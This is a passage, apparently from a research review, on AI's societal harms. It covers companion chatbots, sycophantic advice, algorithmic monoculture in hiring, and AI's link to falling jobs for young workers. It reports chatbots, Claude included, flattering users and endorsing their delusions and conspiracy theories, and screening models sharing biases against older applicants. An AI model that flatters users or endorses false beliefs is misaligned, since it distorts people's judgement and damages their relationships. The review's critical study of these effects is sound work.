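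The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), covers about a year. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. These users chose to talk to AI companions, and some may have done so because their social lives were already shrinking. Only 439 answered the second survey, and those who dropped out may have been the ones who did worst or the ones who lost interest. The study applied a Heckman correction, which estimates who is likely to drop out and adjusts the results accordingly, but the correction depends on assumptions about the missing people that nobody can fully check.

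### What companies find in conversations

Companies can also look for signs of trouble in users' conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentage of users who show such signs in a given week. Multiplying these percentages by the more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users reported in *Who's in Charge?* gives rough numbers of people.

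| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The numbers are large, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

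OpenAI also warns that small differences in method can change the figures a lot, because the signs are so rare. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are in crisis, and the software detects 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, or 999 people. The estimated rate is then almost 0.19% when the true rate is 0.1%, and more than half of the flagged users are not in crisis.

OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. The estimate measures how well the model's replies match OpenAI's description of a good reply, which may not leave the user better off a month later. OpenAI has also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

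*Who's in Charge?* studies something closer to Altman's worry about people who hand over their decisions. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgement, or take over actions that ought to express their own values.

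About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Usually Claude enthusiastically agreed with something the user already thought, such as that the intelligence services were watching him. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. When the researchers included moderate cases of all three kinds, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in those about software.

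Potential harm does not always become actual harm, just as a doctor could mislead a patient who depends on her but usually doesn't. The researchers found signs that users' beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users, for instance, had ended relationships because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways they regretted, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted moral judgement. They consider these rates lower bounds, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

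The software may also have rated some cases as more severe than they were. When the researchers checked it against human ratings on a four-level scale, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. A severe rating for a moderate case would still count as close under this measure.

To illustrate the scale, the paper assumes 100 million chatbot conversations a day and calculates that about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort reality. The calculation applies Claude's rate to other chatbots, whose models and users differ. It also counts conversations rather than people, because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to analysing one conversation at a time. The 76,000 conversations could come from 76,000 people who each had one, or from a few thousand who talk to a chatbot about their delusions all day. The second group would need psychiatric help, but a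 less agreeable chatbot might be enough for the first.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others, the same kind of preference that misled OpenAI in April 2025. Such conversations also seemed to become more common over 2025, especially after May. But this trend comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

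### Advice that takes the user's side

Controlled experiments are better at showing the effects of flattery itself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models took the poster's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the poster was in the wrong.

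Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the agreeable AI were about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In letters to the other person in a quarrel, 50% of those with the agreeable AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. People also trusted the agreeable AI more and were more willing to use it again.

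Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as a societal risk to people's relationships. They measured what people intended or wrote soon after a single exchange, which is good evidence of a short-term effect on attitudes. The study did not track whether anyone made up with the other person in real life, or whether relationships in general were getting worse.

The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. The gap could therefore mean that flattery makes people stubborn, that criticism makes them sorry, or both. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared agreeable AI with neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the agreeable AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective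 less. The two teams share members and asked different questions, so the second study is neither an independent check on the first nor a failed replication of it. Its result suggests that criticism could account for some of the original gap.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Every other day, participants discussed a personal matter with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, while a fourth group used no AI. People with the agreeable AI spent just as much time with other people, but were less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family.

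These figures compare two kinds of AI, so they are more useful for deciding how a chatbot should behave than whether people would be better off without one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that agreeable AI could eventually change where whole populations turn for support. That could happen if people who enjoy their friends' company less start to see less of them. But they might also get used to the contrast, and three weeks is too short to tell which will happen.

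### What could make the harm larger or smaller

Multiplying these effects by the number of users does not give the total harm to society. Lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, so comparing users with everyone else overstates the harm. Trials that assign chatbots at random avoid this problem, but they can understate the harm because they include many people who would never have chosen to rely on one. In the MIT trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot.

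People may also adapt. Of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using chatbots. People may be less likely to give up flattery, though. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one.

The harm also depends on what advice the chatbot replaces. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The same agreeable reply affected both groups' judgement about equally. A friend who always takes your side may therefore do as much damage as a chatbot, so replacing one with the other would change little. Models endorse users more often than people do, but this finding may not apply to friends, because the human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists,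 as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper. Strangers on Reddit are probably blunter than most people's friends. Someone with nobody else to ask might benefit even from a rather flattering chatbot.

Friends who use the same chatbot can amplify its effects, as in Critch and Russell's story about young people who drop out together. Suppose every two people who quit their jobs lead, on average, one more person to quit, and those who follow have the same influence on others. The original 20,000 extra resignations then become 20,000 + 10,000 + 5,000 and so on, or 40,000 in total. If some of the friends were in a trial's comparison group, their resignations would make the chatbot look safer than it is. But resignations can also prevent others, for example if an employer who has lost several people raises pay and so persuades others to stay.

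Quarrels are a clearer case, because each has two sides. Suppose both people behave like the letter-writers and decide independently whether to apologise. The chance that neither apologises is about 6% (25% × 25%) if both have had critical advice, and 25% (50% × 50%) if both have consulted an agreeable AI. When 5% of people use such an AI, both sides will be users in one quarrel in 400, but when half of people use it, both will be users in one in four. A harm that is rare while a product is new could therefore become common as the product spreads, even if the effect on each user stays the same.

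### A study that could settle it

To measure these effects, researchers would have to randomise whole communities as well as individuals. They could randomly assign towns to have the chatbot available to none, 10% or 90% of their adults, then draw lots within each town to decide who gets it. They would then compare resignations among users and non-users. The table shows three invented sets of monthly resignation rates.

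| What happens | Towns without access | Users in 10% towns | Users in 90% towns | Non-users in 90% towns | Everyone in 90% towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects simply add up | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.18% |
| Friends influence each other | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.57% |
| Employers raise pay to keep staff | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.98% |

An ordinary trial resembles the 10% towns, where users quit at the same rate in all three cases. Researchers need the 90% towns to tell whether the harm to society is about what they would estimate from the trial, much larger or close to zero.

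Such a study would have to be very large. People in the same town tend to have similar outcomes, for example because a factory closure affects many of them at once, so each extra participant from that town adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of participants per town and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 1,000 participants per town and a ρ of only 0.001, the multiplier is about 2. To detect a rise from 2% to 2.2% between two kinds of town, researchers would need about 161 towns of each kind.

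A company could give different towns a more or less agreeable version of its model, with ethical review and users' consent, since it is too late to keep whole towns away from chatbots. A gradual release by region would have created a comparison group for OpenAI's flattering update, but the company released it to everyone within about a day. Researchers would also need to survey people who don't use the chatbot about their friendships, quarrels and trust in others.

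Even this study would miss some effects. Towns share the same films, news and politics, so if chatbots changed the whole country's culture, towns with and without chatbots would change together, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

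## Whether shared models make mistakes and ideas more alike

Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers, each of which has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, and it always gives the same verdict on her, the chance is one in five.

Whether the ten employers' errors are independent or coincide, each employer wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and qualified applicants pass eight of the ten screenings on average. If the errors are independent, almost all of these applicants pass several screenings, but if the errors coincide, four in five pass all ten and the rest pass none. An auditor who inspected only one employer would find the same error rate in both cases, because the difference appears only when results are compared across employers.

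Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture. Many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so their decisions and errors coincide. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. Unlike pricing programs, the models don't need to react to each other for this to happen. If five of the employers used one model and five used another, and the two models' errors were independent, the chance of ten rejections would be 4%, or 0.8% with three such models. Having many employers is therefore little protection unless their models make different mistakes.

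### How a better algorithm can leave employers worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can leave employers worse off too. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm can get its list from its own human evaluator or from an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

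The result depends on the firm that chooses second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm has its own evaluator, it gets that evaluator's first choice, unless the first firm has already hired that person. The evaluator's first choice can be a better hire than the algorithm's second. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts, which might do better to meet again and make a new ranking before the second hire.

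Their theorem holds under two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second on that list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though they would make better hires if both kept their evaluators.

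This can be shown with an algorithm that starts out exactly as accurate as the evaluators and slowly improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator, because an independent opinion is useful. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually does equally well with either. By the second condition, a firm using its evaluator does better when its rival also uses an evaluator than when its rival uses the algorithm. So at this point two firms with evaluators do better than two firms with the algorithm. If the algorithm then improves slightly, each firm does better by choosing it, whatever its rival does, but two firms with the algorithm still do worse than two firms with evaluators.

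These invented figures for the expected quality of a firm's hire show the trap:

| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 10.00 | 9.80 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 10.25 | 9.90 |

The algorithm is better for the firm in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 9.90 when they could have had 10.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the quality of each hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They can construct cases with much larger losses, but under some assumptions about ranking errors there is no loss. An algorithm that is far more accurate than the evaluators leaves both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in its model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a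 grave risk" to overall welfare. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem shows that a more accurate model isn't automatically better once everyone uses it, but it gives little reason to expect a disaster for employers. It measures only the quality of the people hired, not the effect on applicants whom nobody hires.

### People whom every system rejects

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this exclusion. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For three systems that each fail 10% of people, the expected share is 0.1%. If the actual share is 0.5%, the ratio is 5.

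In experiments with credit and census data, systems trained on the same examples generally had more similar failures than systems trained on different examples from the same source. Building systems on one shared model did not always make their failures more similar. For photographs of celebrities, systems built this way had less similar failures than systems trained from scratch. Failures were also more similar when measured for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss a person whom every system rejects.

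Many employers buy screening software from the same few companies. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), nearly all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's software. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

The best evidence from real applications comes from another vendor, pymetrics, whose applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. None of the 555 models were language models, and only 42 served more than one employer. On average, the models advised against 42% of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them,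 and among those who applied to ten, the figure was 4%. If the decisions were independent and each application had the average chance of rejection, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues also used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and still found more people rejected everywhere than it predicted.

Part of the cause may be that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days. If someone played badly once, every pymetrics client they applied to in that period assessed them on the same results, even if each client had a different model.

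Someone rejected by ten models may have applied for ten unsuitable jobs. To test this, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of 939 applicants. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so no one was rejected by all of them. But applicants would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from every one below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

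Bommasani and colleagues tested whether human recruiters, who share prejudices too, also tend to reject the same people. They used an earlier experiment in which researchers had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce, which seems to show that employers vary more when they don't share a vendor. But the comparison probably exaggerates how much of the agreement among employers with a shared vendor is due to the algorithms. The fictitious applicants were equally well qualified by design, which gave employers little reason to agree. Real applicants differ, and sensible recruiters would agree about the weakest.

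### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Employers could try to avoid the problem by using language models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this would help. They compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

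These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer measurements show similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of ten agents that ran on the same model had a correlation of 0.68. By the same calculation as for people who live in the same town, the ten agents were worth only 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

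*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This does not by itself show that models from rival companies make similar mistakes, because errors can be correlated even when no forecaster has made a mistake. If two people each gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors would be identical on every toss and therefore perfectly correlated.

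In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) find a similar problem in the research on multiple-choice questions. If half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, two models that each answer 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones correctly will both score 70%. Even if their errors on any particular question are independent, both models will be wrong on about 15% of the questions, because most of their errors fall in the hard half. A researcher who knows only the total scores will expect 9% (30% × 30%). A question with one very tempting wrong answer can also make unrelated models agree.

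When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty, the excess agreement shrank a lot, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But this correction can hide real monoculture. If every model in a study has the same blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the correction will discount the models' agreement on them. OpenAI's models seemed almost independent when the researchers analysed them alone, and much more alike once the comparison included other companies' models. In the larger, more varied set, models still fell into similar groups, apparently by developer, so some of the monoculture there is probably real. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell whether this is also true of the smaller set.

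For an applicant with an unusual career, the useful comparison is between the models and human recruiters, who might have found her application just as difficult or understood it at once. Learning that her application was difficult for every model to assess does not help her.

### What shared models do to job applicants

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 language models and real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the models' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were harms.

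In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten newer models from ten developers, all openly available and small enough to run on a single chip. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented applicants, whose names and graduation dates signalled race, sex and age. The researchers counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other one. If the models had been independent and each equally likely to prefer either applicant, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% before developers trained the models to follow instructions and give answers people want (post-training), and 17.3% afterwards.

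Post-training made the models better at matching qualifications to the job, which seems to explain most of that increase. But it also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants, whose exclusion rate afterwards was 20.1%, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. If employers' prejudices differ, an older applicant can find one who isn't biased against her, but this is much harder if nearly every model has the same bias.

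Uniform decisions can also help applicants. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, each firm had one job to fill. A candidate whom every firm wanted could accept only one offer, so the other firms moved down their lists. The people who found work got jobs they liked more when all the firms used one model, because top candidates had several offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications, which is fairer to people who have little time to apply. Someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one if the firms chose at random, but only twice as likely if they shared a model.

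*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) defends another kind of uniformity, in which firms pool their separate assessments of each candidate into one shared score. In its simulation, the pooled score performed better than a single shared assessment because it used more information. But pooling works only if the assessments differ. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

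Using different models can also make decisions arbitrary. If two equally accurate models disagree about a borrower, whether she gets a loan depends on which bank she visits. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) says that deliberate variation is desirable where this arbitrariness matters less than the risk that every bank rejects the same people, but notes that the public is sceptical of intentional randomness.

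### Stories, essays and research topics

Ideas can become too similar even when none of them is a mistake. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some people could see plot ideas from a language model before writing a story. According to *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), access to these ideas made individual stories more novel and useful, especially those by the least creative writers, but it also made the stories more alike because the writers stayed close to the model's ideas.

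If 100 writers would each have invented a different plot, but 60 of them instead use the same better plot from an AI, each of those 60 stories improves. A magazine editor then has 41 plots to choose from instead of 100. None of the writers has a reason to object, and most wouldn't know that the range of plots had shrunk. People who warn of gradual disempowerment worry that culture could stop depending on people, but it could also narrow in this way while people still write every story.

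*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. These studies compare people with a model working alone, so they probably overstate how much variety is lost when people write with a model's help. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review that combines many experiments, finds that AI makes people's ideas more alike in some settings but not all.

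Less variety is sometimes acceptable if the results are better. *One Tool, One Taste?* also describes a competition to solve practical problems, in which people who worked alone had more novel solutions, while those with AI had more feasible and valuable ones. A company that needs one good solution may prefer the ones produced with AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that, among 52,000 chess players, those who used AI feedback played better but converged on similar openings. They may have converged because they learned which openings are best.

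Science depends on variety because nobody knows in advance which topics will matter. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But as a group they covered a narrower range of topics and moved towards areas with plenty of data.

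This is limited evidence of monoculture because the papers span several eras of AI, including tools much older than language models, so the researchers were not all using the same few systems. They may have converged because AI needs data, and only some fields have enough. Ambitious scientists in popular fields may also have adopted AI first, in which case part of the difference existed before they used it.

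*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited. This could be true even if AI also narrows the range of research, because thousands of papers can each combine ideas in a new way and still be concentrated in the same few fields.

### Whether variety can return

Switching to another company's model may not restore much variety. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different language models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than different people's answers. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that changing a model's prompts and settings did not solve the problem. However, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving AI assistants different personas can make the ideas of the people who work with them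 less alike. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wu and colleagues' result, because they studied what a model produces by itself, while a person can develop a different suggestion in her own way.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that most studies cover only a few combinations of people, tasks and AI. A method that works for short stories may therefore fail for advertising or physics.

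It also matters whether AI changes people's own ideas or only what they write with it. If only the writing changes, variety should return when they stop using AI. Researchers could give some groups of writers the same assistant for a month, give other groups none, and then have everyone write stories without help a month later. One testable prediction is that the groups that had the assistant will still produce at least 10% fewer distinct plots than the others. If they don't, the harm is reversible, at least after a month's use.

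### A hiring test that the claim could fail

For hiring, a specific version of the claim is that language models will leave at least twice as many qualified applicants rejected by every employer as human recruiters would. To test it, researchers could follow people who apply for office jobs at the same three employers in 2027. A panel of managers from elsewhere would first decide which applicants are qualified. Each employer's model and one of its recruiters would then assess every application independently. Researchers would compare the share of qualified applicants rejected by all three models with the share rejected by all three recruiters. The claim fails if, by the end of the year, the models' share is less than twice the recruiters'.

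Recruiters and models judge the same applications, so neither group gets a harder set. This addresses much of the problem that Jo and colleagues identified. The results in the table are invented, with one set for the recruiters and two possible sets for the models.

| | Average rejection rate | All three reject, if independent | All three reject, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 20% | 0.8% | 2% | 2.5 |
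| Models, first case | 20% | 0.8% | 5% | 6.25 |
| Models, second case | 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |

The claim holds in the first case, because 5% is more than twice 2%. It fails in the second, even though the models' mistakes coincide more (a ratio of 10), because the models make so few mistakes that they exclude only half as many qualified people as the recruiters do. The observed share is therefore needed to tell whether applicants are worse off, since the ratio measures only how much the models err together.

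The formula used for the advice chatbot trial gives a sample of about 600 qualified applicants to distinguish 5% from 2%. Showing that the true figure is at least double would take more applicants. Recruiting them would be easier than getting the employers to cooperate. No employer can calculate the indicator alone, because each knows only its own rejections. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to run standard audits that measure how closely different firms' hiring biases match.

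## Whether fewer jobs for young workers can be traced to AI

ADP handles the payroll of American firms that employ more than 26 million people, and its records include workers' ages and jobs, so it can compare hiring across employers. Because of such records, job losses are the best documented of the societal harms that people attribute to AI, though researchers still disagree about whether AI is the cause.

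*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines whether employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, relative to employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. This claim is narrower than the warning that "AI will take jobs", which doesn't specify whose jobs, how many or compared with what. Beginners might be affected first because AI is best at written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, while older colleagues also know things they learned through practice.

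### How the researchers measured the gap

The ADP sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure each occupation's exposure to AI with existing ratings of how far a language model could speed up its tasks. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, with software development among the most exposed and cleaning among the least. The ratings describe what AI could do, so an occupation can count as exposed even if nobody in it uses AI.

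Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, with 890 jobs instead of 1,100 for every 1,000 at the start. This gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and dismissals did not increase. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which is evidence against causes that would affect everyone in those occupations, such as a fall in demand for software.

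The headline estimate rose from 13% (data up to July 2025) to 16% (September 2025) and 19% (June 2026), partly because the method changed. The first two figures came from comparisons within firms, and the third from a simpler measure. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points since then, not six.

A firm that runs short of money may stop hiring altogether. If such firms happen to employ many young programmers, a study could wrongly attribute the drop in hiring to AI. Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month removes this effect.

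These estimates weakened after the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations. Under the first version's sample rules, the decline in the most exposed group is now about 5%, less than half the earlier figure, and could easily be due to chance. Looser rules give declines of about 7% in the most exposed group and 11% in the second most exposed. The most exposed group does not show the largest decline, which counts slightly against the AI explanation.

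### Why a 19% gap does not mean that 19% of jobs have gone

Suppose there are initially 1,000 exposed jobs and 1,000 less exposed jobs. The first row of the table applies the growth rates from ADP's records, and the other rows are invented.

| | Exposed jobs at the end | Less exposed jobs at the end | Gap | Change in total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP's growth rates | 890 | 1,100 | 19% | −10 |
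| Exposed jobs stand still | 1,000 | 1,235 | 19% | +235 |
| Both kinds shrink | 729 | 900 | 19% | −371 |
| Young people switch occupations | 895 | 1,105 | 19% | 0 |

The gap is 19% in every row, although total employment rises in one and falls steeply in another. In the last row, 105 young people who would have taken exposed jobs take less exposed ones instead. Exposed employment falls by 10.5%, but the gap is almost twice that because the switch also raises employment in the less exposed jobs used for comparison.

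In ADP's records, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment at all ages rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no sign of economy-wide job losses. Labour's share of income, one proposed indicator of people's influence, might hardly change either, since these young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample.

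The gap may also be larger among ADP's customers, few of which are very small firms, than in the country as a whole. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment grew about 2 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, and the true difference could be zero. The gap in ADP's records was 13 points over the same period.

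The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where the difference was 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's records. They diverge most for education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The 19% figure is therefore better evidence about office work at ADP's customers than about young Americans in general.

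### What each explanation predicts

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains the fall in jobs for young workers better than AI does. Beginners need supervision and learn from colleagues. Both are harder at a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire beginners. Economists at Google instead blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Hiring has also slowed overall, which hurts young people most because they are the ones looking for a first job.

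| Explanation | When the gap should grow | Where it should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| AI does beginners' work | After firms adopt AI, and more as AI improves | Firms that use AI to automate tasks, whether or not staff work from home |
| Remote work makes beginners less worth hiring | From about 2021, levelling off once firms have adjusted | Firms whose staff work from home, whether or not they use AI |
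| High interest rates | From 2022, narrowing as rates fall | Industries sensitive to borrowing costs, such as construction |
| Slow hiring in general | When hiring slows, narrowing when it recovers | Jobs that people usually start in their early twenties |

### Timing

The decline began rather early for AI to have caused it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that graduates' prospects in exposed jobs began to worsen months before ChatGPT's release. Firms then took time to adopt AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023.

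In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released, which makes him suspect remote work. That date is debatable, because his post in the newsletter Forked Lightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, bases an early 2022 start on a chart by Lambert and Schindler, who date the break to late 2022.

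The later part of the decline in young people's employment fits AI better than the earlier part. During the pandemic, their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose relative to the least exposed, and was up 13 percentage points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came afterwards and continued into 2026, well after interest rates had peaked, so neither the end of the boom nor high rates explains them well. Remote work is harder to rule out, because firms that began training people differently in 2021 might take years to change whom they hire.

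Brynjolfsson and colleagues also widened the possible starting date of AI's effects to anywhere from 2022 to 2024 in a follow-up report in February, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026). The wider range is reasonable given how slowly firms adopted AI, but it makes the explanation harder to refute. If the effects began in 2024, something else must have opened the gap before then.

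### Occupations

Interest rates also don't easily explain the pattern across occupations. Construction is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, the difference between the most and least exposed groups stayed at about 18 points. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office work.

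The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* observes that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market. A general slowdown would explain that rise, but not why young people's employment still grew by 10% in occupations less exposed to AI. More exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them later, and employment in their early twenties depends more on new hiring. However, a similar gap between more and less exposed occupations appears even where few workers have degrees.

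Remote work is harder to separate from AI because both mostly affect office jobs. Lambert and Schindler find a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to AI and their exposure to remote work. Suppose that of 100 occupations, 45 are highly exposed to both, 45 to neither, 5 only to AI and 5 only to remote work. The correlation is then 0.8, and only the ten occupations highly exposed to just one of the two can help distinguish their effects.

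Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires from online CVs in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They measured how the share of hires going to junior workers changed in more exposed occupations, considering each cause alone and then both together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP's records and found the opposite. The table shows the change in the junior share, in percentage points, for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed.

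| | AI alone | Remote work alone | AI, allowing for remote work | Remote work, allowing for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler, 2023–25 | −1.34 | −1.69 | −0.41 | −1.42 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025 | −1.06 | −0.32 | −1.52 | +0.59 |

Part of the conflict may come from the meaning of "junior". Lambert and Schindler classify people by their position and work history, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues go by age. A 35-year-old who retrains as a programmer and takes an entry-level post is junior by the first definition but not the second. The samples differ too. Lambert and Schindler cover people with online CVs in four countries, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues cover American firms that use ADP. Until we know which difference matters, neither result should count for much more than the other.

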